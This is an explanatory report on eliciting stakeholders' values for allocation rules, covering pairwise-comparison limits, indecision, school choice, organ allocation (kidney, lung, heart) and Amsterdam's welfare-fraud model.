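In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) call a value **inseparable** if what it recommends in one case can depend on what the system's decision rule does in other cases. Someone who wants a self-driving car to share harm proportionately between groups can't say whom to spare in one crash without knowing whom the car spares in other crashes. Wanting nobody to receive too little in the long run is also an inseparable value, as is wanting the rule to treat two people alike if they differ only in a trait such as race.

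In the simplest example, a charity has a box of bread and a box of fruit, and a volunteer wants pantries A and B to get one each. The bread should then go to whichever pantry isn't getting the fruit. A volunteer who is asked only where the bread should go, and who gives equal weight to the fruit going to A or B, has exactly as much reason to answer A as B. The same is true if the question is about the fruit.

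Flanigan and Si prove that a value which cancels out in this way does not affect the answers, however many questions the volunteer answers. Suppose the volunteer gives even sharing 90% of the weight and short trips 10%, and A is closer for both boxes. Sharing cancels out, so the volunteer leans towards A both times. The software then gives distance all the weight and sends everything to A. By the volunteer's values, an even split scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and the software's rule scores 0.1. The worst possible rule, which sends everything to B, scores 0.

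Testing the model on new comparisons would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts the volunteer's answers as well as any model could.

Some inseparable values do affect the answers, but the software learns the wrong rule from them. Suppose the volunteer wants 55% of donations to go to A and 45% to B, and measures a rule's failure by adding the squared gaps between the actual and desired shares. If the fruit goes to B, sending the bread to A instead of B reduces the failure from 0.605 to 0.005. If the fruit goes to A, sending the bread to B instead of A reduces it from 0.405 to 0.005. On average, then, it is better to send the bread to A, and the same is true of the fruit. Software that considers each case separately would again send everything to A, although the volunteer wanted nearly equal shares.

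These results assume that people give equal weight to every way the rest of the rule could behave. A real volunteer probably has some idea of where the food usually goes. If they believe wealthy areas get most of it, they may favour the poorer pantry in every comparison. Their concern for fair shares then appears in the data as a fixed preference for poor areas, which the software would keep applying after the imbalance had gone.

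Well-chosen features can reduce the problem. The food charity's features included recent donations, so a volunteer could promote even sharing by favouring the pantry that had received less. The designer would have to add a running total for each neighbourhood to let people express a view about how donations are shared between neighbourhoods.

Flanigan and Si propose **priority-aware learning**. People describe in words how the rule should behave, and the software turns each description into a formula that scores whole rules. Comparisons then help set the weights, and the software asks people to explain their answers in case they mention a priority it has missed. If the volunteer had told the software about the target shares they had in mind, it could interpret the lean towards A correctly. But where a value cancels out completely, this method still needs a different kind of question, such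 as a choice between whole policies, which Johnston and colleagues used for critical-care beds.

Nobody has yet tested the full procedure on people, and turning words into formulas may be the hardest part. "Save as many people as possible" could mean in most cases or in every case, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the person may not know which they mean. In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Finocchiaro, Abebe and Shirali also want participants to influence the goal of an allocation, which the designer normally sets alone. Their analysis assumes the weight each person gives each goal is already known, so it doesn't explain how to find those weights.

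### Conflict and indifference

People may also be unable to choose because their own values disagree. Flanigan and Si treat a person as having several priorities, each with its own authority, and add up the evidence for each option separately. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two totals, so it treats the following comparisons as identical:

| Comparison | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Sum | Difference |
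|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pantries have strong claims | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Almost nothing is at stake | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In Flanigan and Si's model, a person is indifferent if the sum is below a threshold, and in conflict if the sum is large enough but the difference is only a small fraction of it. With both thresholds at 0.25, the first comparison produces conflict and the second indifference. They illustrate conflict with a trolley that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers, and indifference with one that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich.

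To see whether people have trouble deciding in practice, researchers re-examined the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort with choosing. Eighteen people showed at least one sign, and eight did so on two or more of their three comparisons. One person said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" about choosing between a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years and a patient who had no dependents and would gain 20.

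In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people may decline to choose. In their first experiment, 60 participants had to pick one of two kidney patients in each of 15 questions, while another 62 could also flip a coin. The second group chose the coin 30% of the time.

People who wanted to flip a coin between two patients apparently leaned towards one of them but didn't think the lean was enough to settle the matter. If they had no preference and split evenly when forced to choose, the more popular patient in each pair should have received 77% of the forced votes, but the actual figure was 83%. If the people forced to choose were otherwise like those offered a coin flip, people who wanted the coin would have split roughly 71 to 29 when forced.

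The researchers' clearest example is a pair of patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they had that option. A tool that forces an answer would therefore learn to deny people kidneys because of one extra drink a week, a rule that most participants seem to reject.

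In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues looked for the causes of indecision. Each group had 132 participants, who each answered 40 comparisons. The researchers fitted several models to each person who had flipped the coin at least once. A model in which people flip when the two patients seem about equally deserving fitted best for 27% of these people. A model in which they flip when both patients seem highly deserving fitted best for 21%. A neural network fitted best for 28%, but it does not explain why they were undecided. Each model was fitted to only 20 answers, so the best model for any one person is uncertain, but near-equality doesn't seem to explain everyone's indecision.

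To test how much harm forced answers do, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people who weighted five features differently, and software that assumed the Bradley-Terry model. They tried three ways in which undecided people might answer, then measured how much value the resulting rule lost when choosing among five candidates. The table shows the average loss as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss as a share of the largest possible gap.

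| How people answer when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important feature that separates the two | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The rule still chose well in most cases, because the learned weights pointed in roughly the right direction. But the weights were off by 14–24% of the maximum possible error, so anyone who read them as the person's values would be misled.

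Adding a "can't decide" button is the obvious remedy, and in the simulations it also sped up learning. When the simulated people were moderately indecisive, software that used their "can't decide" answers had a total error in the weights of 0.014 after 100 questions, out of a possible 2. With forced answers the error was 0.16, even though the simulated people answered exactly as the software assumed. Discarding the questions they couldn't answer was worse still, with an error of 0.34, because the remaining questions were no longer a fair sample. An undecided answer shows that the two sides are nearly balanced, which narrows the possible weights more than learning which side is ahead. Forced answers did better only when people were undecided about almost everything.

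These simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random noise. Real people might press the button to save effort, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that this would reduce the benefit. A designer could test for this by checking whether someone also presses it on easy pairs.

In the simulations, one button for both conflict and indifference worked almost as well as separate buttons. The distinction may matter more when the answers become votes. McElfresh and colleagues imagine a group that splits 10 to 6 in favour of X when everyone must choose. If they can also answer "undecided", four vote for X, five vote for Y and seven are undecided. The others can reasonably decide for the seven if they are indifferent, but a person should probably look at the case if they are torn. A model that votes on people's behalf would have to detect these situations itself, which seems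 difficult. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), fine-tuning made language models express indecision more often in kidney dilemmas, but they still made errors about when it was appropriate.

### Missing options and features

A "can't decide" button doesn't help someone who wants an option that isn't on the list. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, studied this problem in San Francisco's public schools. From 2011, families ranked as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy the rankings as far as possible. A ranking amounts to many pairwise choices, so it has the same limits. The district hoped for diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools, but segregation increased, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

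The city's African American Parent Advisory Council objected that children had to leave their own communities to reach good schools. It wanted the district to create strong programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources and to protect local children's access to them. Parents cannot make that request by ranking existing schools. Some families without a car could not consider schools that had no bus route. If such a family ranked the nearest school first, the algorithm could not distinguish it from a family that simply liked the school.

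Robertson and Salehi conclude that satisfying preferences was the wrong goal for the district. Even if every child had received their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. The district gave priority to children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools. Most of them could attend their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools.

In *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (2023), Robertson, Albiston and colleagues use the term **preference language** for the form in which people must state their wishes, such as a ranking, a set of pairwise comparisons or a list of weights. They studied two neighbouring school districts over two years and interviewed 27 parents and people who helped parents enrol. They judge a preference language by its expressiveness (the range of needs people can communicate), its cost (the effort this takes) and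 its collectivism (how far combining individual preferences can achieve a community's goals).

Computer scientists use "expressive" more narrowly. In *Relating Preference Languages By Their Expressive Power*, Huelsman and Truszczynski compare formal languages by the preference orders each can express. By that standard, a full ranking of 72 schools is as expressive as possible because families can put the schools in any order, even though they can't use it to request a bus.

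Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weight factors such as distance or language programmes instead of ranking schools. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) makes the same proposal and reports that parents already compare schools in these terms. Families could then say why a nearby school matters to them, but someone still has to choose the factors. Robertson and Salehi think that the community should choose them through discussion, and that families should also have a say in system settings such as whether siblings or neighbourhood children get priority.

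The choice of features can also influence what people care about. A researcher interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* described a resource-allocation project in which some participants at first cared only about resources near them. As they answered comparisons that listed poverty and income, they began to wonder whether these should count too. If the designers had left those features out, the participants might never have raised them. A tool could ask people which features are missing both before and after the comparisons, since seeing examples may help them think of more.

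Formats that let people express more usually require more effort from them. San Francisco parents toured schools and searched disorganised websites to produce their rankings, which is easier for families with time and money. *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews* (2025) notes that people with more social advantages are more likely to take part in such systems, and asks whether the information gained justifies giving them a larger share of public resources. A long questionnaire with every conceivable feature could make this imbalance worse. Robertson and colleagues recommend giving people information and support, and choosing a format closer to how they already think about their needs.

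### The reasons behind a choice

Two people can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose both choose the kidney patient who drinks less. One expects the transplant to last longer, and the other thinks heavy drinkers are less deserving of a kidney. If a new treatment meant that drinking no longer affected the transplant, the first person would want the software to ignore drinking, and the second would want it to keep taking drinking into account. Their past choices would give the software no basis for treating them differently.

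Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers usually check whether a model makes the same decisions as a person, not whether it reaches them in the same way. They cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people expected AI systems to justify moral decisions as fully as humans do. A weighted sum can show which features settled a case, but not why the person thought they mattered.

The simplest fix is to ask people for their reasons, as priority-aware learning does. In Zilberstein and colleagues' heart transplant study, people's written explanations didn't visibly improve predictions of their answers to new questions. But the new questions were of the same kind as the old ones, and reasons are likely to matter most when circumstances change or somebody challenges the rule.

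People's explanations may not be the real causes of their choices. Many of the San Francisco parents had struggled to produce a ranking, yet they firmly defended the final list as the best reflection of their child's interests. A tool should therefore test the reasons people give. For instance, it could ask the person who mentioned transplant survival about two patients with the same expected survival but different drinking habits. Flanigan and Si also suggest using a language model only to help people put their priorities into words, and storing the resulting list and weights in a separate model that each person can inspect and correct.

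### When pairwise questions are good enough

Pairwise questions remain popular because they take little explaining and software can easily process thousands of answers. Lee and colleagues found that participants at the food charity felt confident that their finished models represented their beliefs. Research on voting also suggests that simple formats have advantages. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) had 1,800 people vote on how to spend public money in four controlled elections. People had the best experience when they approved a fixed number of projects. When the researchers used the Method of Equal Shares to combine the votes, the voting format made little difference to which projects won.

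Simple models also need less data. When McElfresh and colleagues trained models on 20 people's answers, a linear model predicted their other answers much better than a neural network did. With 100 people, the neural network was slightly better. Most projects of this kind have few participants, so a linear model is often the sensible choice.

Flanigan and Si found that the standard models describe a person correctly only under two conditions. The person must be able to judge every value one case at a time, and any hesitation must be random noise around a single overall score. Few people are likely to meet these conditions exactly. Judging by the simulations, breaking the second condition does little harm on average. Breaking the first can do far more, as in the bread and fruit example, so designers should ask people directly whether they care about overall shares or equal treatment before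 relying on comparisons.

The features and options also have to cover what people care about. Robertson and Salehi consider preference elicitation useful for building trust when stakeholders have relatively equal power and resources, and they cite the food charity as an example. The charity's stakeholders seem less equal than that, since the staff had nearly half the votes and the people who eat the food had no models. But these stakeholders probably had less to lose from one another than San Francisco's families did.

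The number of decisions and the stakes of each one matter too. A food charity makes many small decisions, so a low average loss is a reasonable standard. A pantry that misses a donation because of a model error can receive another the following week. A kidney patient may not get a second chance, so a hospital should give more weight to the worst-case losses, which reached 39% in the simulations.

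## How have people's values been used to set organ allocation rules?

More than 100,000 people were waiting for an organ in the United States in January 2026, most of them for a kidney, according to The Independent's *Medicare proposes new transplant system rules*. Surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants the previous year. Any rule for allocating organs determines who waits longer, and thousands of people die waiting each year.

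Suppose a donor's lungs become available and three patients could take them. The first will probably die within weeks without a transplant but may not live long after one. The second can wait longer and would gain the most years. The third has antibodies that rule out most donors and may not get another offer for a long time, but is in a hospital 1,000 miles away. Doctors can estimate each patient's chances, but the rule must still assign weights to urgency, survival, fairness to patients who are hard to match, and distance.

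### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Some kidney patients have a willing donor whose kidney they can't take. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap donors, and three or four pairs can trade in a loop. Exchanges use optimisation software to find the largest possible set of transplants, and often several sets are equally large. For example, one pair may have a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so one type B patient misses out. Standard software chooses between those two patients based on technical details of its search.

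Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's judgements to break such ties. They first asked 100 online workers to name four patient features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The workers named age 80 times as a feature to consider and 10 times as one to ignore, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking came next (53 to 5), then general health (44 to 9). The researchers kept these three and dropped the rest, including whether the patient had dependents (18 to 5).

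The researchers then described patients by age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day), and other health (otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission), which gave eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 online workers each judged all 28. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94.0% of comparisons, and the same patient with cancer in remission won 76.8%. Age counted for a lot, but a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank still won 56.1%, compared with 43.5% for a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had cancer in remission.

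Freedman and colleagues used these answers to estimate a weight for each type of patient. The software used the weights only to break ties among the largest sets of transplants, so it always chose a loop of three patients over a swap between two, whoever they were. The researchers decided to put the number of transplants first, and the participants had no say in it. That decision probably affects more lives than the tie-breaks do.

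In simulations, the order in which the weights ranked patients affected the results, but the exact sizes of the weights mattered little. This makes sense if most ties are between two patients, because the software picks the one with the larger weight, no matter how much larger it is. The results are therefore fairly stable when people change their answers to close kidney cases, as long as the ranking stays the same.

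Compared with using no priorities, the weights substantially raised or lowered some patients' chances of being matched. The patients affected were in pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as a type O patient, who can only take a type O kidney, and a type A donor. The exchange can't serve all of these pairs, so the way ties are broken often decides who is left out.

The study was a proof of concept. Freedman and colleagues said that a real exchange would need to involve doctors, policymakers and patients, though they doubted that medical training helps anyone judge how much a patient's small children should count.

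### A points score for lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US organ allocation policy, asked stakeholders for their priorities while designing a lung allocation rule that has ranked real patients since March 2023.

The old policy sorted candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as whether they were inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. **Continuous distribution** replaces the classes with a single score out of 100. Candidates earn points for urgency, expected survival after the transplant, being hard to match, being under 18, having previously donated an organ, and being close to the donor. A candidate at a hospital just beyond a former boundary now loses a fraction of a point instead of falling into a lower class.

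To help set the weights, the OPTN used the **analytic hierarchy process**, in which people compare features instead of patients. For each pair of features, a participant says which should matter more and rates the strength of the preference from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The method treats these ratings as ratios. Suppose someone rates urgency 2 against survival and 4 against closeness, and rates survival 2 against closeness. The weights for urgency, survival and closeness are then in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. If the last rating were 4, the ratings would be inconsistent, because the first and last would imply a rating of 8 (2 × 4) for urgency against closeness, not 4. The compromise weights would be 55%, 34% and 11%.

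These questions are quick to answer, but they don't specify how much the options differ. Whether urgency matters more than closeness depends on the size of the differences in each, just as a house buyer's choice between price and size depends on how much the prices and sizes differ. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020), the OPTN's account of the exercise, illustrates the problem with an estimate of the weights implied by the old policy. Closeness received 81% of the weight, but only because the analysis compared a hospital at the donor's door with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, its weight was far lower, though still the largest.

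The 196 participants took about eight minutes on average to complete the exercise. According to the minutes of the OPTN lung committee's meeting (2020), 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were in the patient group, which included relatives and donors. Many in the patient group lived around Washington, D.C., where a committee member had encouraged them to take part. Only about ten participants were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was.

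Alcorn gave each of six groups the same weight when combining the answers, so about eight laboratory professionals together counted for as much as about 86 hospital professionals. The table compares the combined result with the lung committee's answers, as the OPTN (2021) presented them, and with the weights in the rule. All figures are percentages, and the published community figures add up to 98.

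| Feature | Old policy (estimate) | Community | Committee | Rule from 2023 | Rule from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 4 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past organ donor | – | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Closeness to donor | 81 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

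### How much did the answers count?

The committee did not take the weights directly from the community's answers. It discussed each comparison and participants' written comments. According to OPTN's *Lung Meeting Summary* (2020), it also looked at "exchange rates", which show, for example, how much extra distance a given difference in urgency would justify. It then requested simulations of four sets of weights, none of which match the rule that the OPTN adopted.

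The adopted weights are nevertheless somewhat closer to the community's than to the committee's, with gaps that add up to about 24 percentage points for the community and 34 for the committee. The community and the committee disagreed most about how to weigh urgency against survival. The old lung score gave urgency twice the weight of survival. The committee gave it about three times the weight in its first round of answers and slightly more than twice the weight in its final answers. Every group in the community gave survival more weight than the old score did, and several weighted the two about equally. The adopted rule gives them 25 points each.

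It is hard to tell how much of this came from the exercise. *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021), a presentation by the committee's chair, lists community feedback among the reasons for the new rule. It also reports a simulation in which deaths on the waiting list within a year fell from 435 to 260. That result might have persuaded the committee without any survey. Valapour and colleagues attribute the weights to repeated analyses of past rankings and further work by the committee.

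The definition of "survival" also changed. Participants had rated survival for one year after a transplant, and some commented that this was too short. The final rule counts five years, which seems to respond to their concern, but nobody knows what weight they would have given the five-year measure.

Participants in the lung exercise had less direct influence than those who shaped the food charity's algorithm, but the rule at stake had far greater consequences. The researchers tested the charity's algorithm only on past donations. The lung participants had no vote on the final score, and the committee could ignore any of their answers, though it had to explain its proposal in public and invite comments before the board voted.

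### What happened after the lung rule began

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reports that early studies found higher transplant rates under the new rule. Access appeared to improve for women, shorter patients and some patients with antibodies that rule out many donors. But lungs travelled further, and patients with blood type O, who can receive organs only from type O donors, remained at a disadvantage. The OPTN changed the rule in September 2023 to help them.

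Hospitals and the organisations that recover organs also departed from the ranking more often. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, reported in October 2025 that this rise correlated with the new rule, though the correlation doesn't prove that the rule caused it. Carefully chosen weights have little effect if people bypass the list, and an organ may be easier to place when the top candidates are nearby.

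On 20 November 2025, the OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on closeness from 10% to 15% and shrink the other weights in proportion. The change took effect on 7 May 2026. The board did not take the usual public comment beforehand, and the patient group Lung Transplant Foundation says the lung committee unanimously opposed the change because it feared more deaths among the most urgent patients.

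The change is larger than the move from 10% to 15% alone would have made it, because the board also replaced the formulas that turn miles into points. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the formulas needed to calculate the difference for two adult candidates whose hospitals are 400 and 1,000 nautical miles from the donor. Under the old formulas, the farther candidate scored about 1.3 points less for distance, which was worth about three months of expected survival in the five years after a transplant. Under the new formulas, the gap is 9 points, worth almost two years. In this range, about 315 extra miles now cancel the bonus for blood type O. A modelling study covered by RT Magazine also found that hard-to-match patients lose more priority when distance counts for more.

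The OPTN collected comments that included objections from patients' relatives and from directors of lung programmes in California and Washington. One transplant professional, Neeraj Sinha, criticised the change, then partly reversed his position. He argued that when urgency earns so many points, hospitals have an incentive to wait until patients are extremely ill, and that giving more weight to closeness could weaken that incentive. He suggested that deaths on the list might rise at first, but survival measured from the start of the disease might improve. He offered no data, but a survey about the importance of urgency can't reveal this kind of effect.

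In 2020 the community had ranked closeness as the least important feature. The process did not require the board to consult the participants again before changing the weight given to closeness. The emergency change expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent. Public comments were due by 3 July 2026, according to HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026), and by early November HRSA had announced no final vote by the board.

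The versions for other organs have stalled. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes a concept paper in 2021, a request for feedback in 2022 and a first round of modelling. But HRSA says in *A Year in Review* (2026) that it told the OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until the problem of bypassed rankings was addressed. The statement doesn't name the organs, but it presumably covers kidneys and hearts.

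Hearts still go to patients according to six levels of urgency. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports on a proposed score that is better than the six levels at identifying the patients most likely to die without a transplant. A more accurate measure of urgency would improve any rule for allocating hearts, but it can't determine how much weight urgency should get relative to survival or distance.

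### Asking about outcomes for hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues base their heart study on a criticism of both the kidney and the lung work. They argue that asking which patient or feature should have priority confuses means with ends. In their view, stakeholders should say what they want the whole system to achieve, and software should work out which patients to choose.

Participants in the study therefore compared two sets of yearly results. In one question, option A gained 9.7 years of life per donor heart and option B gained 10.4. Option B also had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list, but it gave 55 fewer transplants to patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose A, choose B or answer "too close to call".

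The study used six objectives, which the researchers developed with clinical experts:

- the average years of life gained per donor heart, compared with staying on the list
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match because of blood type O or antibodies
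- the average distance a heart travels

The questions used hypothetical results that did not have to be achievable under any real policy, so the researchers can reuse a person's weights if medicine or the supply of organs changes.

The software chose its questions in two phases. For up to 30 questions, it split the remaining range of possible weights near the middle, as in the active elicitation described earlier. This narrows the range quickly at first but can stall before the weights are precise. In the second phase, it searched for the person's favourite among millions of possible results, each represented as an arrow of the same length.

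Among arrows of equal length, a person's favourite is the one that scores highest under their weights. It points in the same direction as the weights, so finding it reveals them. For example, if the weights on two objectives are 0.6 and 0.8, the favourite result of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, while (0.8, 0.6) scores only 0.96. The software draws a small sample of results, asks the person for more comparisons to rank them, and discards every result that the answers rule out as the favourite. It repeats this until few enough remain to compare directly.

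If a person's answers are consistent, this procedure is guaranteed to find weights within a chosen distance of the true ones. In simulations with inconsistent answers, the procedure had 30% less error than another method that needed about as many questions.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, answering an average of 39.8 questions each (range 17 to 74). The researchers excluded people who quit partway through, on average after about eight questions.

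Each participant then answered ten more questions chosen at random. The fitted weights matched 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" answers. The figure rises to 91.2% if disagreements count as matches when the model put the two options no more than 0.1 apart. This test is generous because a policy has to choose even when two options are close.

In the earlier comparison on 13 participants, language models did no better than the linear model. They did best only when the researchers gave them the person's fitted weights. Without these, they correctly predicted at most 73% of the answers.

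The average weights across participants were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the overall transplant rate, 0.10 for hard-to-match patients, 0.09 for disadvantaged communities and 0.04 for distance. Relative to the average, people differed most on hard-to-match patients, where the standard deviation of 0.16 was larger than the average weight. A few participants therefore probably cared a great deal about these patients, while most gave them very little weight.

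### What the simulated heart policy achieved

The researchers next looked for a policy that would score well under the average weights. They used software to work out which patient should have received each heart from January to March 2019, given full information about who would arrive later. They then trained a neural network to imitate these choices without information about the future, and tested it in a simulator on the real sequence of events from April to December 2019.

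They compared it with current US policy, a simple rule that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most years, and the best possible choices in hindsight.

| Outcome | Present policy | Most years gained | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
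| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Share of best possible score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy reached 0.95 of the best possible score and the present policy 0.66. The simple rule used no survey answers and reached 0.92, so it achieved about nine-tenths of the optimised policy's improvement over the present one. Accounting for people's other priorities reduced the years of life gained per heart by about 0.1 but raised the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities by more than five percentage points. This higher rate is the clearest benefit of using weights from the survey, and it could matter a good deal to patients in those communities.

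The score is also based on the 26 participants' weights. The present policy was never designed to do well on it, and a sample of heart patients or surgeons might produce different weights. The finding that the optimised policy is better depends less on the sample than the figure of 0.66 does, because that policy did better on five of the six objectives. Only someone who cared a lot about distance would have a reason to prefer the present policy.

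Some people care a lot about distance, but the participants gave it a weight of only 0.04, so a 20% increase in how far hearts travelled counted little against the optimised policy. The OPTN's board raised the weight on closeness for lungs partly because it thought long distances were contributing to bypassed rankings. The simulation has no objective for whether hospitals follow the list, so if longer trips led them to bypass it more often, the real gains would be smaller.

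The years gained are also predictions. A policy that favors patients with the highest predictions will tend to pick some whose predictions are too optimistic, so its advantage could shrink in practice. The neural network would also be harder for patients to understand than the lung score. Heart patients under this policy would have no table like the one lung patients can use to look up how many points they would lose if the donor were 100 miles farther away.

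### Does asking about patients confuse means with ends?

The criticism applies fairly well to the lung exercise. A participant who wanted fewer deaths might have rated urgency highly, but whether that reduces deaths depends on how many patients deteriorate while others go first, and on how hospitals respond. Simulation is much better suited to such questions than a participant's intuition. Asking about outcomes also lets people express concerns about overall shares, such as the share of transplants that goes to disadvantaged communities, which they can't do by choosing between two patients.

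But the heart study's own list mixes means and ends. The distance a heart travels matters to almost everyone only because transport costs money and takes time. Participants had to guess how much money and time, just as they would in a survey about patients. Even the overall transplant rate is partly a means to longer lives.

A deeper objection is that some people have moral views about how a patient should be chosen, whatever the totals. Two policies could produce the same six results even if, when two patients have equal medical claims, one policy holds a lottery and the other favours the patient without a criminal record. Many people would object to one or the other, but a participant in the heart study would see identical columns of numbers and could only answer "too close to call".

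The kidney study found evidence of such views. When Freedman and colleagues asked which features a policy should ignore, participants readily named some, and most did not accept race as a basis for priority. These answers are about the grounds for a decision. Someone who thinks it is wrong to rank patients by race is unlikely to change their mind if they learn that doing so would add 0.1 years of life per organ.

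The points for past organ donors in the lung score are another example. People may think that someone who gave a kidney years ago is owed something in return. Few candidates are past donors, so giving them points would barely affect any total. Most groups in the lung exercise ranked this priority last or second to last, but staff from organ procurement organisations ranked it first. In the heart study, those staff would have had no way to express this preference.

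Zilberstein and colleagues could reply that a view about procedure can be added as another objective, such as the share of past donors who receive a transplant. That might work for past donors, but it works less well for a prohibition, because a weighted sum lets enough of one good outweigh any amount of another, and people who support a prohibition reject that kind of trade.

A designer could ask both kinds of question. People would first say which features the policy must never use and which claims it must honour. Their preferences about outcomes would then guide the choice among the remaining policies. Each restriction may mean fewer lives saved or fewer years of life gained, and simulation could estimate how many. Participants could then use the estimate to decide whether they still wanted the restriction.

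## What have cities and welfare agencies tried, and how much did residents decide?

Somebody has to rank patients waiting for lungs, so the OPTN could only ask people how to do it. A city that wants to screen welfare applications with software could also ask whether to use it at all. Amsterdam asked a council of welfare recipients and their advocates for advice on such a system, and the council told the city to drop it. The city removed some features from the model and still tested it on real applicants.

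### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that more than half of these welfare investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. Officials hoped it would send fewer people to investigators, and that investigators would find problems in a larger share of those cases. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

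They also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. It learned from 3,400 past investigations which of these tended to go with errors. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model gave each application a risk score and marked applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation.

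The Participation Council had up to 15 members, who were benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to them in the autumn of 2021 and met them twice more. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, recalls that members wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They also objected to processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. In their letter, they put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. That seems about right, since caseworkers had been flagging around 7% of cases and more than half of the investigations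 found nothing.

The developers removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and the city says they were more careful with personal data. These changes addressed some of the council's comments. The rest were about whether the system should exist, but the city kept building it. The council stopped taking part after six months.

### Who chose the definition of fairness?

Leaving out sensitive features did not make the model fair. None of its features recorded nationality, but in a 2022 test on recent applications, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Other features can be correlated with nationality, and the model was trained on investigators' past decisions, which may have been biased.

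How biased a model looks also depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged people, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
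| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth because a larger share of the flags on them were mistakes.

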